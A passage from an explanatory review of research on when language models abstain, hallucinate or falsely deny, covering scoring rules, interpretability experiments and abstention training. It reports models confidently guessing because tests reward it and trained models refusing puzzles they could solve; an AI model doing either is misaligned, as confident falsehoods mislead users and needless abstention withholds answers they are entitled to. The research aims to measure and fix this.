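Here α sets the strength, and *x* · *d* measures how much of the pattern *x* already contains.

Such changes can have side effects. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injecting concepts shifted a model's answers to all yes-or-no questions. This shift fully explained the model's apparent success at detecting the injections. Control questions like Lederman and Mahowald's are therefore essential.

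### Errors that vanish when the wording changes

Rewording is the easiest of these tests to run because it needs no access to the model's internals. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used it to sort wrong answers to factual questions from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in equivalent wordings, with several instructions and different amounts of randomness in token choice.

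If the model answered any version of the question correctly, Kim and colleagues called the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which many people answer with "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model gave a confident wrong answer to every version, they called the error a "confabulation", a narrower use of the word than the clinical one. A third group contains questions that the model never got right but expressed doubt about at least once. The table shows how the errors divided when the researchers used ten wordings.

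| Instructions | Right in some version | Confidently wrong in every version | Never right, but doubtful at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentions "I don't know" | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Missing information is therefore an unlikely cause of about six in ten errors. The invitation seems to turn most of the persistent errors into abstentions. But a single "I don't know" in any version moves a question into the third group, so the model may still have been confidently wrong in most versions.

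The distinction between wording-dependent and persistent errors helps predict which errors other methods can correct. Methods that detect signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the wording-dependent errors they flagged but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Because supplying information is an intervention, this is causal evidence that some of those errors came from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on what the models can't reach, because an eleventh wording might get a correct answer after ten failed.

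The rule that a model knows a fact if it answers correctly under at least one wording doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. If a model that knows nothing has a chance *g* of being right each time, the chance that at least one of *n* independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ. For most open questions, *g* is close to 0. For a yes-or-no question it may be 0.5, and ten wordings would produce at least one right answer by luck 99.9% of the time. To test a false "no", a researcher should instead compare how often each wording gets a "yes" for true items and for false ones.

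### How familiarity switches off "I don't know"

A model's abstentions may depend partly on whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into simpler patterns called *features*, few of which are active at once. One feature was active for names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine".

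Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Removing the feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature instead made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These interventions show that the features affect abstention, although the added patterns were about twice as strong as the model's total activity at that point.

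The "unknown" feature also affects recall. A model retrieves facts about a name through *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Strengthening the feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for names the model knew. An "I don't know" produced this way may be partly true, because the model has temporarily lost access to the facts.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The table shows how this works and how it can fail.

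| Question about | "Known" features | "Can't answer" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport Michael Jordan plays | Active | Suppressed | "Basketball" (correct) |
| The sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown name | Inactive | Active | Justified abstention |
| A paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active, because the name is familiar | Partly suppressed | Names a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write (false claim) |
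| A fact the model has learned about a name it fails to recognise | Inactive | Active | Unneeded abstention |

The researchers confirmed the third row by weakening the "known" features, which eventually made the model decline to answer. The last row is an inference. In the closest experiment, they weakened the "known" features during the question about Jordan, and the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline that question, so the account is incomplete.

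This mechanism explains unneeded abstentions better than it explains denials. It could cause a false "no" to a question about knowledge, such as "Do you know this player?" Ferrando and colleagues asked a model a similar question, whether it was sure it knew a certain name, and found that strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced its preference for "yes". Without intervention, however, the model preferred "yes" even for unknown names, so its usual error was claiming to know names it didn't.

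The mechanism suggests two explanations for ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. Maduro's familiar name may have switched off the default "I don't know" response, leaving ChatGPT to give the answer that best fitted its outdated information. Alternatively, the default itself may have produced the denial, since Claude's "can't answer" features are also active when it disputes a user's assumption. Both explanations are guesses, because neither study traced the denial of an event.

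### Answering questions that have no answer

A model can also detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models flawed maths problems, such as a calculation using an operation that the problem never defined, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems, depending on the model. Otherwise they made up the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

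When the researchers interrupted the attempts that never finished and asked for an answer, more than half produced a correct "I don't know" at some point. By the end of the reasoning, probes distinguished flawed problems from sound ones with more than 80% accuracy in most models.

The probes' success is only a correlation, so they might have picked up signs of a flaw that the models never used. Liu and colleagues also used a monitor of the models' internal activity to decide when to encourage abstention. This raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% in the model that had abstained least and from 54% to 78% in the one that had abstained most, while accuracy on sound problems fell by only one or two percentage points in both. This shows that the signal is useful to an outside monitor, but doesn't prove that the models' own answers depend on it. The errors were also false claims that an answer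 existed, which is the opposite of a denial.

### What holds back a "yes"

Interventions have shown more directly that something like a strict criterion can cause false denials. The evidence comes from concept injection, where the experimenter knows the right answer is yes. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They found "gate" features that promote "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, which each contribute a little evidence and together suppress the gates, allowing a "yes".

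To test this, the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection. The share of "yes" answers fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also made the model begin its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and then name the thought. It named the right concept 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% without the reset. The reset therefore caused false denials while leaving most of the information about the concept available, although an injection also makes the model more likely to say the concept's name.

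In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". A group of 32 attention heads affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two other heads affected which position it reported.

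When the researchers combined the first group's activity from an injection at one position with the second group's activity from an injection at another, the models named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. Resetting the first group made the models answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the location. Because there were eleven possible answers, a general shift towards "yes" can't explain these results. However, the researchers chose concepts that the models located well, so the results don't show how often such denials occur without intervention.

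In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the "yes" seems to disappear shortly before the model answers. They converted the activations at each of the model's 64 layers into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. This evidence is correlational, so it can't show what caused the drop.

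Rewording the question gave further evidence that the information was present. When the researchers described the injection precisely, the model's accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing. When they asked vaguely whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68%, and it rose to 84% when they added filler text unrelated to the question. As with the explanatory document in the same study, saying yes more often can't by itself explain a gain this large.

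### Denials learned in training

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. After that training, it gave no false alarms but missed most injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern in its activations that produces refusals. With a fairly weak injection, correct reports rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

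Most of this change was in the criterion, c, which fell from about 2 to about 0.5. It is less clear whether discrimination, d′, improved, because that depends on the original false-alarm rate. d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8 if that rate was 0.5%, but fell from 2.1 to 1.8 if it was 0.05%. The gates were still there after the removal, so they are apparently a separate obstacle to a "yes".

In another experiment, the researchers trained five models to prefer replies that affirmed having internal states, or something that plays the same role, over replies that denied it. Correct reports of injections rose in most cases, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training on emotional replies instead greatly increased false alarms, so a change of tone doesn't explain the improvement. The two interventions together are good evidence that a learned habit of denial can cause false denials. But the habit seems to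 raise the model's criterion for saying yes rather than make it say no regardless of the evidence, because even the unaltered model sometimes said yes.

The evidence that a denial is just a fixed phrase is weaker. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, using stock wording such as "As an AI language model". When asked for a diary entry as itself, the same model used AI vocabulary in only 1 of 25 entries and otherwise described a human day. The paper argues that if the type of text explains the diary, it may explain the denial too, so the denial can't count as a report about the model. The finding is a correlation between the type of text and the answer, and nobody can check whether the denial was false.

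### Right content, wrong source

Some of Gemma's denials contained possible traces of the injected concept. After an injection of "mirrors", the model said it detected nothing, then mentioned "the inherent limitations of self-perception". After "irony", it compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke". Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treated these concepts as a natural continuation of its own reasoning. If so, it made a source error by mistaking an injected concept for its own.

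A few examples can't establish that an injected concept influenced a model's denial, especially since a question about injected thoughts might prompt remarks about self-perception even without an injection. A better test would be to have people who don't know which concept the researchers injected try to match each denial to its concept. If they succeeded, that would show that the concept had influenced the reply, but the model could still have denied the injection because it applied a strict criterion for reporting one.

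The best causal evidence about source errors is Lindsey's "bread" test, in which an injected concept made Claude falsely claim an inserted word as its own. To test whether false denials have the same explanation, a researcher could let a model choose a word, remove the earlier activity that prepared it to say that word, and ask whether it meant to say it.

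## Scoring answers so that honest abstention pays

Developers compare versions of a model partly by their scores on standard tests, so tests that give no credit for "I don't know" can favour models that rarely say it. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions, and its headline score is often the percentage answered correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on it, first without further instructions and then after telling them to make their best guess when unsure.

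| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini gets more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini gets more right. Most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were probably justified, because the instruction led it to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred but get only about 6 more right.

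### Why guessing never loses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score than abstaining, even when *p* is 1%.

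"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

The arithmetic proves that guessing raises the score, but it doesn't show that models guess because developers pursued higher scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect on guessing. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though abstaining lowered its percentage of right answers.

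They also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. This result has little bearing on false denials, which are answers to yes-or-no questions. The exact lower limit subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. This amount is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one, so the limit falls below zero. The argument about scoring applies to both kinds of question.

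### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and the points that go with it:

- a right answer earns 1;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*).

An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score for answering is above 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0, it loses nothing, as in ordinary marking.

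Earlier versions of the SAT also penalized wrong answers. The proposal goes further by stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and by applying the penalty to the tests that developers already compete on. A separate test of false answers would have less influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

In the earlier 200-item example, the penalty for wrong answers changes which respondent ranks higher. One respondent never abstained and gave 148 right and 52 wrong answers. The other, with separate criteria for claims and denials, gave 100 right and 20 wrong answers and abstained on 80 items. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, their scores are 148 − 52*L* and 100 − 20*L*.

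| Cost of a wrong answer | Never abstains | Abstains on 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | −8 | 40 |
| 9 | −320 | −80 |

The abstaining respondent scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1.5 points. This penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.6, the share of the 80 items that the respondent would have got right by answering.

With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, both respondents score below zero and would have done better to abstain on every question. A respondent with the same knowledge who answered only when at least 90% sure would get about 28 answers right and slightly fewer than 2 wrong, for a score of about 12. A respondent therefore needs to know the penalty to choose the best threshold.

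On yes-or-no questions, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be above 1 to discourage guessing. One of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1, guessing the likelier answer never loses points on average. A net score like AA-Omniscience's can therefore discourage guessing on open questions but not on yes-or-no questions.

The same reversal occurs with real models. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This check lowered right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. The check improves the overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one.

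### Marking a "no"

A denial has to count as an answer, with the full penalty if it is false. A marker following AbstentionBench's instructions would probably make the mistake of treating "No, but my information ends in 2024" as an abstention. If a marker gives 1 point for true denials and 0 for false ones that mention a cutoff, a model can deny everything without losing points, as long as it mentions a cutoff each time.

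For example, if the threshold is 0.75 and a model is 70% sure that an event didn't happen, it should abstain, because a "no" would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average. With the lenient marking, the same "no" would earn 0.7 points on average.

The mix of true and false items can also affect scores. The next table compares the abstaining respondent with one that says "no" to everything, when a wrong answer loses 3 points. The abstaining respondent errs at the same rate on true and false items, so its totals don't depend on the mix.

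| Items | Respondent | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true, 100 false | Abstains when unsure | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 100 true, 100 false | Always says "no" | 100 | 100 | 0 | −200 |
| 20 true, 180 false | Abstains when unsure | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 true, 180 false | Always says "no" | 180 | 20 | 0 | 120 |

On the unbalanced test, constant denial wins by 80 points, and raising the penalty doesn't change the gap because both respondents give 20 wrong answers. Constant denial makes sense for someone who knows that nine in ten items are false. But its score reflects the mix of items rather than any knowledge of them, and the same policy would do badly with users who ask mostly about things that happened.

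If an existing test is unbalanced, a researcher can average the scores for true and false items separately, then take the mean of the two averages. Constant denial earns −3 per true item and +1 per false item, for a mean of −1. The abstaining respondent earns 0.2 on each, so its mean is 0.2 and it ranks higher, as it should. However, 20 true items give only a rough estimate, so a new test should have equal numbers of true and false items.

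False claims and false denials can also carry different penalties. If a false claim loses 1 point and a false denial loses 9, a model should say "yes" when it is more than 50% sure that something happened, "no" when it is more than 90% sure that it didn't, and "I don't know" otherwise. These penalties would suit a question such as whether a patient has a dangerous allergy, where a false "no" could do much more harm than a false "yes".

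### Scoring a stated probability

Answers such as "probably not" need a score that depends on the confidence stated. A *proper scoring rule* gives respondents the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) both assess models' confidence with the Brier score, which is strictly proper. The score for one answer is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability that an event happened and *y* is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a capture a 0% chance scores 1, the worst possible score, if the capture took place. A model that says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it took place.

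To see why honesty pays, suppose that a respondent believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The respondent can change only the first term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.3, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, and a flat "no" gives 0.30.

The difference must be squared. With the plain difference between *q* and *y*, an answer of 30% would have an expected score of 0.42 and a flat "no" would still have 0.30, so the rule would reward false certainty.

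The Brier score is also closely related to the threshold rule, since accuracy minus the Brier score tests a model at every threshold at once. Let *q* now be a model's confidence that its own answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multiplying the rule's points by 1 − *t* gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. The model should answer only at thresholds below *q*. Averaging its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives *y* − (*q* − *y*)², which is the answer's accuracy (1 or 0) minus its Brier score.

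A Brier score for a model's confidence in its own answers can mislead when used alone. A model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, and Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to calibration error. When the model estimates the probability of events, the score also depends on what share of them happened. If one in ten happened, a model that gives 10% for every event scores 0.09 without any information about individual events, while if half happened, giving 50% for every event scores 0.25.

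### Whether models respond to the stakes

A better score could change which models developers choose, or they could use it in training. It would be simpler to tell an existing model how it will be scored, which works to some extent with people. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study demanded more confidence before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was severe, though their average threshold of 0.84 was still below the 0.91 that would have earned the most.

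Wang and colleagues tested ten models with a method they call RiskEval. They used questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they told the models that a right answer would earn 1 point, "ABSTAIN" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would bring a penalty of up to 100. They also asked for each model's "best answer" and its confidence, but didn't state the confidence level below which abstaining would score better on average, which can be worked out from the penalty.

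The models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51% when wrong answers lost 10 points or more. At those penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano's choices to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on just 19% of the questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

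Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often state their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support only the second claim, because the models' confidence was also far too high, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. All ten models scored below zero at the high penalties, even when the researchers applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence.

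GPT-5-mini's results on GPQA Diamond are better evidence for the whole conclusion. Its calibration error was 0.09, but at high penalties its decisions to answer or abstain matched its confidence on only 16% of questions. Applying the threshold from outside the model raised its score, divided by 1 plus the penalty, from −0.18 to slightly above zero.

Zong and colleagues got models to abstain more often with a prompt they call I-CALM. It sets a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", requests a confidence figure, and adds five principles, including truthfulness, humility and not making assumptions without evidence. A model that abstains must still give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The prompts for all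 rows requested a confidence figure.

| What the prompt announced | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers | 85% | 49% | 25% | 4% |
| The same, plus 0.4 for "I don't know" | 69% | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| The same, plus the five principles | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

The extra abstentions were mostly on questions the model would have answered wrongly. With the full prompt, about 20% of the model's best guesses after abstaining were right, compared with about 64% of the answers it gave without abstaining. The full prompt separated errors from right answers best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

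Used alone, each of the five principles reduced the share of wrong answers from 42% to between 37% and 40%. The humility principle reduced it to 38%, and so did "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding", which doesn't mention uncertainty. Part of the effect may therefore come from a solemn tone rather than from humility in particular.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

RiskEval changed the size of the penalty, while I-CALM's main comparison added a reward for abstaining. When Zong and colleagues instead raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the share of wrong answers hardly changed (42.5% against 41.8%), which agrees with RiskEval's findings.

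The size of a modest reward for abstaining made little difference either. With a penalty of 1, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 60% to 90%, but without the principles, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell only from 69% to 65%. A reward of 40 had a large effect, but the model still gave 68% of the right answers it had, when it should have answered nothing because a right answer earned only 1 point. It seems to have treated the reward as general encouragement to abstain, without calculating when abstaining would score higher.

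The reward can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini abstained on 15% of the questions even when the prompt mentioned no reward. I-CALM's prompts instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know and let it add a guess afterwards, whereas RiskEval's requested its best answer. The questions also differed, since PopQA tests memory for facts and RiskEval's question sets mostly require reasoning. The models may have differed too, because I-CALM's appendix lists the identifier for "GPT-5 mini" as GPT-5.5. Testing one model on RiskEval's questions with I-CALM's prompt would help separate these explanations.

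Kalai and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more on SimpleQA when told that abstaining would earn more credit. When the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When it was equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so they still answered far too often.

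With I-CALM's full prompt, GPT-5 mini scored 0.34 points per question, up from 0.24 without the principles, but it would have scored 0.40 by saying "I don't know" every time.

Software that applies a threshold to the model's stated confidence may work better than asking the model to apply one itself. Zong and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 mini a simpler prompt, which mentioned neither points nor principles, and keeping only its most confident answers. Of these, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% of the same number of answers under I-CALM. With Llama 3 8B, the software threshold did worse, with 57% wrong compared with 52% under I-CALM, so a developer would need to test both methods on their model.

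## Training models to abstain and checking what the training changed

Developers can also train a model to abstain, for example by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of the replies it should give. In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced a fine-tuning method called R-Tuning. They had a model answer questions with known answers, added "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, and then trained the model on these examples.

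R-Tuning can mislabel what a model knows, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. Its labels also describe the model before training, and training may change what the model knows.

Most newer methods use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing in training, as it does in tests, so the methods below change the reward.

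### How to check what changed

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may have become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may just say "I don't know" more readily. A researcher can tell these apart by testing the model on some questions it can answer and some it can't, then calculating d′ and c with "I don't know" as the "yes" response. *H* is the abstention rate on questions the model can't answer, and *F* is the rate on questions it can. A positive c now means a bias against abstaining.

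The table gives an invented example with 100 known and 100 unknown questions. For simplicity, the model is always right when it answers a known question and always wrong when it answers an unknown one.

| | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | Right | Wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 5 | 95 | 70 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| After training A | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
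| After training B | 70 | 5 | 95 | 30 | 2.2 | +0.6 |

Both kinds of training remove 40 wrong answers, but only Training B improves the model's self-knowledge. Training A also loses 25 right answers and hardly changes d′, so it has only shifted the model's bias. It still removes more wrong answers than right ones because the model could already tell, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. Counting the errors avoided and the right answers lost is therefore not enough to show that self-knowledge has improved.

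The researcher should find out which questions the model can answer by asking each one several times without the option to abstain, and should repeat this after training in case the model has learned or forgotten something. Some questions should come from subjects that the training did not cover.

The test should also include questions that rest on both true and false assumptions, because a model can learn to reject assumptions in general. Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions had this effect, with a d′ of only about 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On yes-or-no questions, the researcher should count false claims and false denials separately.

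### Penalties for wrong answers

TruthRL, a method by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, gives one fixed reward for right answers, another for abstentions and a third for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes it as close to one setting of the paper's own method, Reinforced Hesitation, in which a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. This applies the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests to training. A model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when λ = 1, or more than 91% sure when λ = 10. As in tests, the penalty has to be above 1 to discourage guessing on yes-or-no questions.

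Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 3,994 difficult maths competition problems, with a different penalty for each copy. They tested the copies on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. The values of d′ and c in the table are rough estimates. They are based on how the copy trained without a penalty did on the problems where each other copy mostly abstained. For example, the copy with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained on problems that account for 35% of the unpenalised copy's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones.

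| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.2 | −0.1 |

A penalty of 1 worked well, removing nearly half of the wrong answers while losing about 1 right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 right ones. This is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the higher penalty raises the average score from about 0.30 to 0.35 per problem.

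Larger penalties mostly made the model more likely to abstain. They did not make it better at choosing when to abstain, since d′ fell slightly as the penalty rose. A shift in the criterion can sometimes change d′ too, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that self-knowledge got worse.

It is harder to tell whether the first step, from no penalty to a penalty of 1, improved self-knowledge. The unpenalised copy abstained too rarely to measure how well it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It may have had the same information as the penalised copy without using it. Researchers could test this by making the unpenalised copy abstain on the 6% of answers to which it gave the lowest internal probability, then comparing the errors avoided with those the penalised copy avoided by abstaining.

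Training affected abstention much more than instructions did. In a similar experiment with medical questions, before a model's penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues stated in its prompt that a wrong answer would lose either 1 point or 5 points. The model abstained on 6.6% of questions with the 1-point penalty and 5.9% with the 5-point penalty. They also trained a single mathematics model on varying penalties, each stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points with the stated penalty, compared with 34 percentage points among the separately trained copies. A developer who needs different levels of caution may therefore have to train several models.

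### Abstentions that were not needed

The trained models sometimes abstained on problems that a copy with the same starting point could solve. In mathematics, the unpenalised copy got 34% of its attempts right on the problems where the copy with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained. It got 75% right on the problems where the copy with a penalty of 10 mostly abstained.

Mohamadi and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle is set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what five to seven inhabitants say. With a penalty of 1, the model solved 77.5% of the test puzzles, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. When the researchers repeated each puzzle it had abstained on, up to 64 attempts in all, and accepted the first answer it gave, it solved 92.5%,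 abstained on 0.5% and got 7% wrong. About four in five of the abstentions eliminated this way became right answers, so the model had often abstained on puzzles it could solve in another attempt.

The copy with a penalty of 10 always abstained on two example puzzles that the unpenalised copy solved on 86% and 88% of attempts. Those abstentions could be reasonable, because both figures are below the 91% needed to justify an answer. But the penalised copy also abstained on 72% of its attempts at a puzzle that the unpenalised copy always solved, and it answered correctly the rest of the time. A copy with a penalty of 20 eventually abstained on everything.

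What researchers find can also depend on when they check. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. An early check would have suggested that the model had learned to abstain on almost everything. The later difference between easy and hard puzzles doesn't necessarily come from the model's knowledge of its own ability. Before training, 90% of its attempts at hard puzzles reached the length limit, compared with 25% of its attempts at easy ones, so it could have learned to abstain whenever its reasoning grew long.

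### Facts and unfamiliar questions

The medical experiment depended more on remembered facts. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice questions, most of them short. Without a penalty, the model got half of the test questions right and half wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 32% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on the other 46%. With a penalty of 5, it abstained on 93%.

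At a penalty of 1, d′ was about 0.6 for the medical questions, compared with 1.6 for mathematics, calculated the same way. The medical figure looks worse than it is because each question had four possible answers, so some of the "right answers lost" were lucky guesses that the model had good reason to withhold.

On longer questions, each describing a patient's case, the unpenalised model was about as accurate as before, at 52.5%. But the copy with a penalty of 1 now abstained on only 24% of questions and got 33% wrong. Its d′ was about 0.5, close to the earlier value, while c rose from about 0 to +0.75. The model seems to have kept most of its ability to choose when to abstain but lost much of its caution on questions that looked unfamiliar. A developer who had tested it only on short questions would have expected fewer errors.

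### Rewards for accurate confidence

RLCR, a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is the answer's accuracy (1 or 0) minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. After training, the developer can choose a confidence threshold and treat any answer below it as an abstention, without training another model.

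Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model of this type on their mathematics problems and compared it with the copies trained by Reinforced Hesitation.

| Penalty | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLCR, confidence of at least 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 | Reinforced Hesitation | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 10 | RLCR, confidence of at least 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |
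| 10 | Reinforced Hesitation | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The methods did about equally well at the low penalty, but at the high penalty RLCR lost many more right answers. Its results at a threshold of 83% explain most of the loss. At that threshold it abstained on only 13% of the problems, so it must have stated a confidence between 83% and 91% on about 41% of them. About 92% of those answers were right, but the 91% threshold removed them all because the model had rated them slightly too low. A small calibration error can therefore remove many right answers if many answers lie near the threshold. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison and trained the RLCR model themselves.

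### Questions that have no answer

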